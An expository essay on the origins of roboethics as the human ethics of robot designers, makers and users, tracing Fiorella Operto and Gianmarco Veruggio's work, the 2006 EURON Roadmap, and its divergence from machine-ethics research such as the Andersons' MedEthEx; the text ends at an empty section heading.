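# Fiorella Operto's view of roboethics as the ethics of robot designers, makers and users

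## Operto, Veruggio and the start of roboethics, 2002 to 2004

Roboethics is the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. It concerns what those people owe to everyone their machines affect, not how to give robots a morality of their own. This is the view of two Italians who worked together in Genoa: Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council, and Fiorella Operto, who had studied philosophy and made a career of explaining science to the public.

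Veruggio and Operto have also each stated this view separately. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, a 2010 interview with both of them, Veruggio said that the ethics belongs to the humans and ruled out any "ethical chip" in a robot's hardware. In *Elementi di roboetica*, Operto (2018) wrote that the key element of roboethics is the study of the ethical principles of those who design, produce and use robots. She contrasted this with "artificial ethics", the founders' name for ethical rules that engineers implement in a robot's control system.

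### Operto and the Scuola di Robotica

Fiorella Operto (1949–2026) came to robotics through popular science. According to Citemos' *Fiorella Operto* (2017), a short curriculum vitae, she co-founded a series of science books after studying philosophy. She then worked with laboratories in Europe and the United States to bring research to non-specialists through novels, theatre, documentaries and music. Later she worked with the robotics department of the National Research Council. In 2000 she co-founded the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), and by 2017 she was its president. According to Up2Europe's *Fiorella Operto*, a committee of roboticists and humanities scholars set up the School, a non-profit association, to spread knowledge of robotics among students, teachers and the general public.

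Much of her work there was in education. She won an Italian prize in 2008 for promoting Roberta, a project that uses robot kits to interest girls in science, and for many years she coordinated European Robotics Week in Italy. On 1 June 2026, euRobotics reported in *Fiorella Operto (1949-2026)* that she had died in May. It cited her colleagues at the School, who remembered her commitment to excluded people, who in technology are often women and children. She brought the same concern to her ethics, warning in the 2010 interview that engineers who model human emotions and facial expressions for "social" robots often draw on stereotypes of gender, race and class.

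According to the curriculum vitae, the original idea of roboethics was Veruggio's, and Operto worked with him in 2004 to promote it. The word and the formal definition are therefore his, but the symposium and several of the main texts are the work of both.

### The word and the Sanremo symposium

*EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), a survey of ethical problems in robotics that the School coordinated for the European Robotics Research Network, dates the coining of the word "roboethics" to 2002. Operto, writing twelve years later, says Veruggio founded roboethics in 2003, when robots were appearing in educational entertainment and the debate about their risks was intensifying. The 2002 date is better supported for the word, since it comes from Veruggio's own project, four years after the event. Operto was dating the start of the field, which may have come after the word.

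In the slides *Roboetica*, Veruggio (2015) also dates the definition to 2002. It describes an applied ethics that develops scientific, cultural and technical tools that "different social groups and beliefs" can share. These tools are meant to encourage the development of robotics for the good of society and individuals, and to help prevent its misuse against humankind. Veruggio was a roboticist, and from the start he wanted roboethics to expand and improve robotics, not only restrain it.

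Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, credits José María Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, and the roboticist Paolo Dario with the earlier term "technoethics", which Galván presented at a workshop on humanoid robots in 2001. Veruggio's word, "roboethics", was narrower. According to the Roadmap, it succeeded because it recalled "bioethics", which people already knew, and because a name makes a subject easier to take seriously.

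The word "roboethics" was officially launched at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 in the Sanremo villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. The closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists Dario's laboratory in Pisa and Galván's theological institute as the School's partners. Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, led a delegation from Japan, and Ronald Arkin came from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Veruggio opened the meeting as the School's president. The report does not name Operto, but in the 2010 interview she said that she and Veruggio were among the organisers, who worked with roboticists and humanities scholars.

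Two proposals came out of the final round table. Kazuo Tanie suggested a special committee within the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He was the society's president, and it set up a committee the same year. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network, suggested a workshop. The network later paid for one, which led to the Roadmap.

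### One accident and two questions

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen. A child runs in, the robot swerves, and the water scalds the child's grandfather.

Applied ethics is ethical reasoning about the problems of a particular practice, such as medicine or computing. In robotics, this includes reasoning about what the designer should have done. Perhaps a home robot should carry boiling water only in a closed vessel and at walking pace, or not at all. The maker may have skipped tests with running children, or the family may have ignored a warning. In the 2010 interview, Veruggio named some of the duties that apply to robots in the home. Designers should guarantee that others can trace how a robot evaluated a situation and what it then did, because its evaluation may be unreliable and ill-intentioned people may tamper with it. An investigator could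 use this record to try to tell a faulty sensor from a bad design decision or sabotage.

Machine ethics, by contrast, is research on building machines whose own behaviour follows ethical principles. Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and the Andersons are among those who have worked on it. Researchers in this field would ask what the robot should have been built to decide. It could have stopped abruptly and risked splashing the child, dropped the pan, or swerved as it did. Their remedy for the accident would be to improve how the robot makes such choices.

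Neither question settles whether the robot itself did wrong. A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong, and stricter definitions also require that others can hold it responsible. Under Veruggio's strict definition, a robot would be a moral agent only if it had a conscience and chose its actions freely, with a full understanding of their consequences. He treats such a robot as hypothetical. He regards existing robots as tools, and holds the people who created them morally responsible for what the robots do. His two questions also have an order, because someone has to decide which swerve is acceptable before anyone can program it. Veruggio assigns that decision to roboethics. Operto likewise describes machine ethics as a second level that derives from roboethics.

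### Four views of what a robot is

Not everyone in the field shared the premise that a robot is a tool. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) recorded four views they found among roboticists and the public, each centred on a different question.

Many people hold that robots are only machines, however sophisticated, and will never have consciousness, free will, or more autonomy than their designers gave them. On this view, the ethics of robotics is a branch of engineering ethics, and the main question after an accident is whether the designers and makers took enough care.

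Galván holds that robots have an "ethical dimension", which lies in the human purpose behind the machine rather than in any moral sense of its own. Galván argues that technology is one of the ways in which human beings differ from animals, and that a humanoid robot, like language, is a symbolic device people create to extend their own powers and to act with charity. In the interview, Veruggio quoted Galván as denying that a machine could have free will at all. Before asking the engineer's question about the kitchen, Galván would ask why the family wanted a robot there, and whether it helps them to care for the grandfather or replaces their care.

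The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that robots can be moral agents, able to do good or evil and to have good or evil done to them, whether or not they have mental states, free will or responsibility. He calls this "mind-less morality", and its appeal is that it doesn't require solving the problem of machine consciousness first. The central question becomes which of the robot's actions are good or evil. The scalding can count as an evil action by the robot. But Floridi's definition separates acting from being responsible for the act, so a person could accept it and still blame the manufacturer and make it pay for the harm. Much of the disagreement between Floridi and Veruggio is about how much the term "moral agent" includes.

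The last view comes from J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute in the United States, who expects robots to become a new species, better than humans morally as well as intellectually. Hall, whom Veruggio quotes at length, argues that people who care about the future should want it in the best hands, and that machines with a finer moral sense would look after everything people value better than people do. If we can build such machines, he concludes, "we are bound to do so". Even in this view, the duty to create these moral superiors falls on human designers, and the machines would become the better judges only once the designers had fulfilled it.

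Veruggio and Operto did not choose among the four views in 2006, though Veruggio leaned toward the first. In the 2010 interview he defined a robot as an autonomous machine that senses its surroundings and does work, adding "Nothing really romantic about it!", and he proposed marking the robot's version of a human property with a star, as in "intelligence*". Yet in their joint article of 2006 he and Operto also called robots the first "alien intelligence" that humanity will live with, and Veruggio accepted that a learning robot may behave in ways its designers cannot predict. That fits badly with the claim that a robot has only the autonomy its designer put into it, but the founders' position requires only the weaker claim that no existing robot can bear responsibility for what it does.

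### Cerqui's three attitudes

If the responsibility is human, it matters whether roboticists accept it. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the Sanremo symposium, identified three attitudes in the two days of debate, and Veruggio described them the following year. Some roboticists regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others considered short-term questions in terms of good and bad, holding, for instance, that robots should respect social conventions and help elderly people. A third group thought about long-term matters such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

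Cerqui's scheme is poor evidence of how common each attitude was. The accounts of it give no numbers, and the roboticists most indifferent to ethics probably did not attend a symposium on the subject.

Indifference was nevertheless the attitude that the founders most needed to change. Roboticists with short-term or long-term concerns disagree about which duties they have, and argument can change their minds. Indifferent roboticists deny that they have any duties. If the robot cannot take responsibility for the scalded grandfather and its designers refuse to, responsibility falls on the family that bought it, who know the least about how it works.

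Veruggio had two further reasons for worry. First, he said in 2010 that abstention ends up favouring the strongest, meaning that multinational corporations would steer robotics if roboticists did not. Second, nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", when a shocked public in many countries was already demanding a halt or strict controls. Roboticists could do better by starting early. This second reason appeals to self-interest as much as to conscience, which may have made it the more persuasive one for engineers.

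Engineers who are indifferent to the ethics of their work can reasonably reply that legislators should set limits on technology, and that private scruples are no substitute for law. Operto considered a similar argument in 2018. She wrote that without a shared roboethics, a researcher with doubts about a sensitive project must choose alone between continuing and giving up, and she asked whether this was a problem for the individual conscience or for institutions. She traced the indifferent attitude to nineteenth-century positivism, and thought that perhaps nobody would still defend it in public but that many professionals conformed to it in practice. She cited no survey for this, but she had spent two decades among roboticists. Her judgement implies that the Sanremo symposium had changed engineers' public statements more than their conduct.

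Operto had mentioned a possible cause in 2010, when she spoke of an "inferiority complex" that keeps some engineers from seeing anything universal in their work. Following the historian Paolo Rossi, she traced it to the ancient contempt for manual and mechanical trades. She was explaining why the public knows so little about robotics, and did not mention Cerqui's scheme. But an engineer who thinks of the job as mere technique has little reason to expect it to raise moral questions.

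Operto has some criticisms of the other attitudes. She notes that the short-term group's "good" and "bad" are the values of industrialised countries, a point already in Veruggio's 2005 account. In her retelling, the long-term group asks what robots are for, which it never quite did in Veruggio's account. She answers that robots will be very useful if people employ them for the benefit of humans, then raises the harder question of who decides what counts as a benefit.

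### The parents of roboethics

In the 2010 interview, Operto said that roboethics "was not born without parents". It takes its principles from applied ethics already in wide use, and she said computer ethics and bioethics had covered many of its problems before. Her list of these problems includes the dependability of machines, addiction to technology, the digital divide, the preservation of human identity, the emotional bonds people form with machines, and the accountability of autonomous systems.

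Veruggio and Operto took four headings from computer ethics: privacy, accuracy, property and access. These apply to robots in the home without much change. A robot that navigates by camera records the family it lives with, and somebody has to decide who may see the pictures, who is responsible for errors in the data, who owns the data and who has access to it. The link with bioethics is closest where robotics enters the body, as with the robotic prostheses that Veruggio had mentioned in 2005.

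This ancestry supports reading roboethics as the ethics of people rather than robots. Bioethics addresses doctors and researchers, and computer ethics addresses the people who build, own and use computers. Neither began with the question of how tools should behave. The ancestry also invites the objection that roboethics hardly needs a name of its own if established fields already cover its issues. Operto, however, claimed only that they cover "many" of them. According to the joint article of 2006, robotics is special because people are trying for the first time to replicate an intelligent and autonomous entity. The older fields are least helpful on this point, because a surgeon controls where a scalpel goes, while a robot in a kitchen can choose its own path around a child.

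## Why the 2006 Roadmap chose human ethics

### How the Roadmap was made

The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) was already drafting a research roadmap of what robotics laboratories should develop over the next 20 years. In 2005 it funded a companion project on ethics, which the Scuola di Robotica coordinated. The organisers chose people who had taken part in earlier events on technoethics or roboethics, were interested in applied ethics, and had a "cross-cultural attitude". They asked each participant for one major contribution in their own field and a few on other topics, even outside their expertise.

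The group met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. Micheli (2006) announced on the School's behalf that the week had ended and offered to exchange ideas with other institutions in *19.704 on roboethics*, a notice to a mailing list for humanities scholars. Release 1.1 of the Roadmap followed in July, for restricted circulation.

Veruggio, who coordinated the work, counted more than 50 contributors from the sciences and humanities. The organisers had picked people who already cared about ethics, so that number is weak evidence of what roboticists in general thought. The contributors declined to issue a declaration of principles because, they said, a workshop was not an institutional committee entitled to write one. They called the Roadmap an "Open Work", a directory of topics that parliaments, industry, schools and the mass media should help to extend.

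Under the heading "Human Centred Ethics", the 2006 Roadmap named as its target "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", and set aside the robot's own artificial ethics. The same passage appears in two texts from December 2006. Veruggio was the sole author of the first, a conference paper titled *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, in which he thanked Operto for her "invaluable contribution" to roboethics. He and Operto both signed the second, an article. Operto therefore put her name to the choice and the reasons for it, though the three texts do not show who first wrote the passage.

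### The ten-year horizon and the urgent cases

The Roadmap's contributors looked ten years ahead, as far as they thought they could reasonably forecast from the robotics of 2006. They considered it premature to discuss consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity in robots, so they left out the debate over whether people should avoid treating robots as slaves, or owe them the respect and rights of human workers. They chose human ethics over artificial ethics "for the same reasons".

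The forecast was sound, since nobody had built a conscious robot by 2016. But it supports only part of the conclusion. A robot may need consciousness to have rights or deserve blame, but it can follow ethical rules without it. For example, an engineer can program a robot that isn't conscious to stop before it hits a person.

In their account of humanoids, Veruggio and the other contributors wrote that robotic intelligence includes the ability to evaluate and judge actions. They expected that within a few years people would be living with robots that had self-knowledge and autonomy, "in the engineering meaning of these words". A machine that evaluates its actions needs standards to evaluate them by, and that need fell well within the Roadmap's ten-year horizon. The horizon is therefore a good reason to leave out robot rights but a poor one to leave out artificial ethics.

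The contributors also thought other problems were more urgent. They named terrorism, implants, the augmentation of the human body, and the use of military robots against populations without such technology. According to CORDIS's *ICT implants a potential threat to human dignity, says ethics group*, the European Group on Ethics also warned that non-medical implants could threaten human dignity and democratic society, because others might use networked devices inside the body for surveillance or manipulation.

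Yet the Roadmap's entry on health care barely addresses this worry and doesn't mention surveillance through implants. It covers artificial limbs, organs and senses, but the problems it lists are mostly cost, size, breakdowns and the surgeon's reduced dexterity. The contributors recommended a joint committee with bioethics specialists and high standards of security and reliability.

The contributors gave military robots more attention. Their list of problems includes liability for crimes, robots' inability to manage the complexity of a hostile scenario, and the dehumanisation of soldiers with augmented bodies. But they also listed unemotional behaviour, "potentially more ethical than humans", among the benefits. This claim is about the robot's conduct, and nobody can check it without working out what ethical conduct in a robot soldier would be. The urgency of military robots is therefore also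 a reason to study artificial ethics. The contributors could reply that a group with one week should begin with the people who order, build and deploy the weapons, since those people can act on advice now. That is a fair defence of their priorities, but it gives no reason to leave artificial ethics out permanently.

### The premises of artificial ethics

The contributors also thought it "absolutely clear" that, unless roboethics took deep root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be missing, but they did not explain why.

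If the 2006 Roadmap meant that nobody would try to build moral machines before society was ready, its bibliography is evidence against that claim. It lists Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992), Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1995) and Wallach's 2002 paper on creating an artificial moral agent, a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts.

The argument is stronger as a point about who has the authority to choose a robot's rules. The Roadmap's contributors observed that ideas of dignity, freedom and privacy differ between cultures and religions, and they asked which kind of ethics was correct for robotics. They also thought it almost inevitable that designers would reproduce their own conception of intelligence in their robots. Designers could easily do the same with their values. A care robot might perfectly follow its designer's rule about when to override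 a patient's wishes, even though patients and their families had no reason to accept that rule.

Even so, "deep rooting" is a demanding condition, and robots will be moving among people before society meets it. Any robot that does so already follows some rule about whom to avoid first, whether or not anyone has debated that rule. An engineer could reasonably work on roboethics and artificial ethics at once, testing rules in small trials and bringing the results to the public. The argument also treats roboethics as a precondition for artificial ethics, which would make little sense if artificial ethics were impossible.

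### A choice for the first release

The contributors said they knew of the rival approach, artificial ethics, and had read papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions. They acknowledged that robots might one day be moral entities like human beings, or even more so. But they chose to limit the scope of "this 1.0 release" to the people involved. If they had believed that a machine could not be moral, they would have had a simpler and stronger reason to leave artificial ethics out.

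The wording became firmer within months. In July the contributors still listed as an open question whether roboethics was the ethics of robots or of robotic scientists. Another question mentioned the need to "implement Roboethics in robots", which fits badly with their choice of human ethics. In December Veruggio and Operto dropped the first question and changed the second to refer to implementing "an ethics". Veruggio made the same changes in the conference paper. They may only have been tidying the text, but the edits removed an ambiguity about what "roboethics" meant.

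The 2006 Roadmap had made human ethics the target of its first release. In *Interview of Veruggio and Operto* (2009), Veruggio used the phrase about designers, manufacturers and users to define roboethics, without restricting it to a first release. The change matters because a definition, unlike the Roadmap's choice of scope, does not come up for review after ten years.

### Principles and precaution

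Because the contributors had chosen people as their subject, they could take their principles from documents written for people. They listed thirteen, including human dignity and human rights, informed consent, privacy, the sharing of benefits and responsibility towards the biosphere. They referred to United Nations covenants, the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005). Member states had adopted the UNESCO declaration four months before the workshop, and it bases its principles on respect for human dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms.

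Few of these principles would work as commands to a robot. Informed consent, for instance, requires someone to explain a risk and respect a refusal, which is the duty of the hospital that brings in a surgical robot. The principles can also conflict. The contributors listed "Privacy vs. traceability of actions" as an open issue. They noted that any code of conduct would need guidelines for reconciling principles that seem to contradict each other, but they did not write such guidelines for robotics.

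For uncertain risks, the Roadmap's contributors adopted the precautionary principle as worded in the 1998 Wingspread Statement. Under this principle, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. This suits robots that learn, because they can be unpredictable. The contributors added a warning from G. Tamburrini that precaution "should not produce paralysis of science and technology". They did not say how serious a threat must be, or how strong the evidence, before a manufacturer must withhold a product.

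They also claimed to derive other rules, including non-discrimination and data protection, from the precautionary principle. That principle concerns uncertain harm and does not obviously lead to either rule. The human rights documents are a better basis for both.

### Duties in the humanoid entry

The main body of the Roadmap is a taxonomy of eight fields, including humanoids, factory robots, home robots, military robots and educational robots. The contributors listed benefits, problems and recommendations for each field. For factory robots, they listed higher productivity as a benefit and job losses as a problem, and recommended welfare policies and education to help workers move to new jobs. They said that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced practical ethical cases, so most of the problems they listed were forecasts.

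The Roadmap's contributors thought that humanoids combine almost all the characteristics of other robots and so raise nearly all of their problems. The humanoid entry is therefore a good test of how well the Roadmap turns problems into human duties. The contributors wanted working groups within standards committees to study possible international rules for commercial robots. They described the features that such rules might require, but mostly didn't say who should provide them. The table lists what they wrote beside the duties that seem to follow from it.

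| Problem | Stated in the Roadmap | Inferred duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the robot's own evaluations | No specific recommendation | Designers test the robot's judgements and publish the conditions in which they fail |
| Traceability | A recorder like an aircraft's black box | Manufacturers install it; owners preserve the record after an accident |
| Identification | Identification and serial numbers, as for cars | Manufacturers number each robot and record who bought it |
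| Safety | Operators should be able to limit the robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour is not guaranteed | Designers provide the control; operators learn to use it and do so in time |
| Security | Hardware and software keys against improper or illegal use | Manufacturers build and maintain the locks; owners protect the keys |

Suppose a humanoid robot in a care home drops a resident while lifting her out of bed. Investigators can identify the robot from its serial number, and its recorder shows that it wrongly evaluated her grip as secure. The contributors offered no specific remedy for such failures of a robot's own evaluation. The Roadmap does not state that designers should test these evaluations with frail people, although that duty is easy to infer.

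If the staff had seen the robot misjudge a grip the week before, they should have restricted it to supervised lifting. The contributors said only that operators should be *able* to limit a robot's autonomy, which puts the burden more directly on whoever designs the controls. If someone had tampered with the robot, investigators would ask whether the manufacturer's locks were adequate and whether the care home had guarded its keys.

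The recorder may also have filmed the resident undressed, which is a separate problem. Although privacy was not on their list of humanoid problems, the contributors recommended encryption and passwords for sensitive data, but they did not say who should hold the passwords.

A larger gap concerns liability. The contributors listed assigning liability for "misbehaviours or crimes" as a problem for home, networked and military robots, but made no recommendation about it in any of the three entries. This is a serious omission in a document about human responsibility, because the care home, the manufacturer and the designers could all accept that people are responsible for the fall and still blame one another.

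Later roboticists have tried to divide the work more exactly. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, cite the EURON document and likewise hold humans, not machines, responsible. They divide a robot's life into five phases, from design and manufacture to maintenance after deployment. In the first phase, designers, developers and integrators are accountable for such things as the choice of materials, software architecture, documentation and risk assessment. An independent organisation should then verify the prototype. They also want accountability for any later change to hardware or software, such as an update that alters how the care robot lifts people.

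### The final recommendations and what followed

The Roadmap ends with four recommendations: to bring roboethics before the European Group on Ethics, to build an international and interdisciplinary community on the model of bioethics committees, to open a special interest group within EURON, and to promote public discussion. None calls for a law or for research on artificial ethics. The recommendations fit the contributors' belief that roboethics must first take root in society.

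When the South Korean government was reported to be drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio welcomed the effort in *Model behaviour*, but said that a charter should contain answers, while roboethics was still identifying the real questions.

European policy soon moved away from the Roadmap's approach. *Make Way for the Robots!* (Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir, 2019) traces how industry, scientists and lawyers shaped the European robotics agenda, drawing on interviews, a workshop and more than 300 documents. In 2010 EURON and an industry-led network joined in a project called euRobotics, which two years later produced a proposal for a Green Paper meant to start a debate on robot law. The proposal's main authors were industry representatives, who treated ethical and legal issues as obstacles to remove. It referred to the Roadmap but, according to Rommetveit and colleagues,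 "sidestepped" it.

The proposal was meant to cover only issues specific to robots, so it dropped any issue that remained when the word "robot" was replaced with "device". It therefore did not analyse privacy, equality and dignity further, all of which are among the Roadmap's thirteen principles. It then put forward a form of "electronic personhood" for robots, although the contributors in Genoa had put off the question of robot rights as premature.

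## How roboethics and machine ethics divided, 2004 to 2012

The Roadmap's contributors set aside the question of how to build ethical rules into a machine, but other researchers were already working on it. Okamoto (2013), in *ロボット開発をめぐる二つの倫理学* ("Two ethics of robot development"), traces machine ethics to a 2000 paper by the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues, and finds that the field developed independently of the Italian movement at about the same time. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped organise a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. They edited a special issue of a journal in the summer of 2006, just as the Roadmap began to circulate. *Why Machine Ethics?*, by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), appeared in that issue.

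### Ethics for the machine itself

In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) contrasted their field with computer ethics, which had traditionally dealt with how people use machines. Machine ethics would instead ensure that a machine behaved acceptably towards its users, and perhaps towards other machines. Operto counted computer ethics among the fields that roboethics grew out of, so the contrast also separates her field from theirs. But the Andersons cited nothing by her or Veruggio, and do not seem to have had roboethics in mind.

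They gave three reasons for the work. Autonomous machines can harm people unless engineers add an ethical component. A frightened public might otherwise stop research on such machines. Researchers who try to make an ethical theory precise enough to compute may find problems in it that philosophers have missed.

An engineer might program a kitchen robot never to carry boiling water in an open pan. The philosopher James Moor would call this robot an implicit ethical agent, because the engineer has done the ethical thinking and the robot only follows the rule. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to calculate the best action. The Andersons wanted explicit agents because such a machine can justify its choice by citing a principle and can apply that principle in situations its programmer did not foresee.

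They claimed only that a machine without intention or free will can still do the right thing and give an acceptable reason for it. They did not claim that the machine would be responsible for its choices. Responsibility requires intention and some kind of free will, they wrote, and it would be difficult to establish that a machine has either. Their view of blame was close to that of Veruggio, who also denied that existing robots are responsible for what they do.

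### How MedEthEx handles a refusal

The simplest theory to program is act utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one with the best total consequences. For each person affected, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability. It adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. The Andersons thought a machine could do this at least as well as a person, with fewer mistakes and less favouritism. But such a sum can justify sacrificing one person to benefit others, so they preferred a theory with several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one.

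A theory of this kind needs a procedure for cases where the duties conflict. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen built a system that learned such a procedure for a single medical dilemma, and used it in an advisory program called MedEthEx. In this dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm (nonmaleficence) and to promote the patient's welfare (beneficence). Each action receives a score for each duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

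Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection because of an irrational fear of the drug. The scores below are illustrative and use the Andersons' scale.

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Accepting the refusal earns only +1 for autonomy because a decision driven by irrational fear is not fully autonomous. The program subtracts the scores for one action from those for the other, then checks the differences against minimum values it has learned. Under the learned rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence, so the worker in this case should try again.

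If the patient refuses because of a settled religious conviction, the decision is fully autonomous. Accepting the refusal then earns +2 for autonomy, and the difference becomes −3. Adding up the differences would still favour trying again by 5 points, but under the learned rule the worker should accept the refusal, even if the patient may die.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases of this form. The researchers gave the system the right answers to four of them, and the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. The system started from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, and refined the hypothesis until it fitted the examples. The resulting rule gave the right answer in the other 14 cases.

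The result is clean, but the problem is very small. The researchers took the right answers from a book on medical decisions and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. The user also has to answer the program's questions about the case. Judging whether a frightened patient's refusal is autonomous may be harder than applying the rule.

The Andersons used the same rule in EthEl, a prototype that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the expected benefit. EthEl then decides for itself when to remind the patient and when a refusal is serious enough to notify the doctor.

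### From operational morality to full moral agency

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a health worker, but some machines act too quickly for that. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen called the software of existing autonomous systems "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without explicit moral reasoning. One of their examples, quoted in Peter Danielson's review of the book, is the 2003 American power blackout, when software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. They argued that such systems should take possible harms into account themselves. According to Okamoto, they also thought that market and political pressure would defeat any resistance to developing artificial moral agents.

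In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) explained that the stages he and Wallach had in mind depend on how autonomous a machine is and how sensitive it is to the ethically relevant facts of a situation.

At the stage of operational morality, designers decide in advance what the machine should do. This works where the machine has few options and its surroundings are mostly predictable. A hospital cart that follows a marked route and stops at any obstacle would be an example.

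Functional morality requires the machine itself to have some capacity for moral reasoning. In a more open environment, the cart would have to recognise that the obstacle is a collapsed patient, and choose between waiting, calling a nurse and clearing the way for a stretcher. Human beings have full moral agency. Allen left open whether machines could ever reach it, and said the boundaries between the stages were not sharp.

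Danielson thought this emphasis on autonomy distracts engineers from other ways of preventing harm. Lifts raise no moral dilemmas about whom to hit, because the shaft keeps them away from people. Surgical robots can work in medicine because a surgeon controls them in real time. Danielson also objected to grouping power plants with programs that collect personal data from the web, since the companies running them have plenty of time for human oversight.

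Danielson was not writing as a roboethicist, but these objections suit roboethics, because people decide how much autonomy to give a machine before anyone needs to give it morals. The objections do not help when a machine already in use must act before anyone can supervise it.

### The "ethical chip" and the star

Veruggio stated his position most sharply in the 2010 interview with him and Operto. He said that roboethics was neither an "ethical chip" in the hardware nor any "ethical behavior" in the software. He was defining the term, and did not say that engineers could not or should not write such software. He then described two schools. "Robot-Ethics" studied the safety and security procedures to implement on robots, while roboethics, his own position, dealt with robotics as a whole.

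Veruggio used starred terms such as "intelligence*" because he worried that when roboticists apply words like "knowledge", "intention" and "emotion" to machines, listeners assume that the machines have the human properties. He compared this to reasoning that because dogs have four legs and this thing has four legs, this thing is a dog. Mathematicians put a mark over a variable to distinguish an estimate from the true value, and the star similarly distinguishes a robot's property from the human one. A robot that makes a sad face would have sadness*, as a reminder that it feels nothing.

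The star is a useful precaution, but "ethics*" may still be worth building. Just as a robot with only intelligence* can find its way across a kitchen, one with only ethics* might avoid scalding someone. Allen, interviewed for the same booklet, used the word "artificial" in much the same way. He said that artificial sweeteners are not sugars, and that calling moral agents "artificial" helps people remember their own part in shaping them. He and Veruggio were guarding against the same mistake, but only Allen wanted to build artificial moral agents.

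### Three levels and three meanings

A year later Veruggio, Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos tried to clarify the terms in an editorial for a special issue on roboethics. They distinguished three levels: the human applied ethics they called roboethics, the code of conduct that designers build into robots, and the morality of a hypothetical conscious robot. They called the second level "robot ethics or machine ethics", thereby including the rival field in their own scheme.

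Veruggio and the philosopher Keith Abney drew a similar distinction in "Roboethics: The Applied Ethics for a New Science", which Stanford CIS (2011) lists as the epilogue to an MIT Press volume on robot ethics. The table compares both accounts with Wallach and Allen's stages. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| 2011 editorial | Veruggio and Abney | Wallach and Allen |
|---|---|---|
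| Human applied ethics | Study of the ethical issues that robotics raises in society | No equivalent stage |
| Code that designers build into robots | Moral code that programmers give a robot | Operational and functional morality |
| A conscious robot's own morality | A robot's conscious ability to reason and choose freely | Full moral agency |

The accounts differ most over the robot's built-in code. In the editorial, only a conscious and free robot can be a moral agent. Veruggio and Abney let people judge that a robot acted morally when it obeyed its code, and immorally when it did something it ought not to do, even because of a bug or a designer's lack of foresight. They can judge it this way even though the robot is unaware of its code and is only "following orders". On this account, the kitchen robot that scalded the grandfather may have acted immorally, though nobody could hold it responsible.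 This view is close to Floridi's "mind-less morality" and applies moral language more broadly than Veruggio had in the editorial.

Veruggio and Abney also presented their distinction as three meanings of one ambiguous phrase. The editorial made the stronger claim that the built-in code depends on human applied ethics.

### Does the built-in code depend on human ethics?

In the editorial, roboethics produces both the guidelines that define acceptable behaviour for a robot and the means of enforcing them. MedEthEx supports the claim about guidelines, because it learned its rule from cases that ethicists had already answered. If they had thought that a religious refusal deserved no more respect than a frightened one, the system would have learned a different rule. EthEl likewise depends on a doctor's estimates of harm and benefit.

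Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü favoured building ethics into machines, but they reached a similar conclusion in *Robots*, a survey of the arguments about ethical robots. They wrote that engineering ethics governs the people who develop machine ethics, so a robot's built-in ethics does not remove the responsibilities of its designers and manufacturers. Okamoto proposed an "ethics of machine ethics" for the philosophers and engineers in the field, which would include the question of whether anyone should build artificial moral agents at all. Okamoto thought Wallach and Allen had hardly raised that question.

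These are good reasons to think that humans must set the standards, but not that building the standards into machines is unnecessary. A fire door also depends on safety regulations, but they protect people only once someone installs the door.

Veruggio accepted that robots may behave unpredictably, and in 2010 he said that ethical reflection does not require a human to approve every action in advance. A robot that acts without approval in a situation its designers did not predict therefore needs built-in rules to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A contributor to Philosophy Now similarly writes that machines will need functional morality once their designers can no longer predict how they will respond to new inputs.

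Roboethics and machine ethics also depend on each other. The Andersons wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly stated the rule their system learned, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements. In the epilogue to their book, Wallach and Allen likewise discuss how designing artificial moral agents changes people's understanding of themselves as moral agents. One rule for 18 cases is a small contribution to ethics, but it suggests that a roboethicist who waits for society to settle the standards before anyone builds them into machines may miss something that would help to settle them.

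### Operational morality and ordinary safety work

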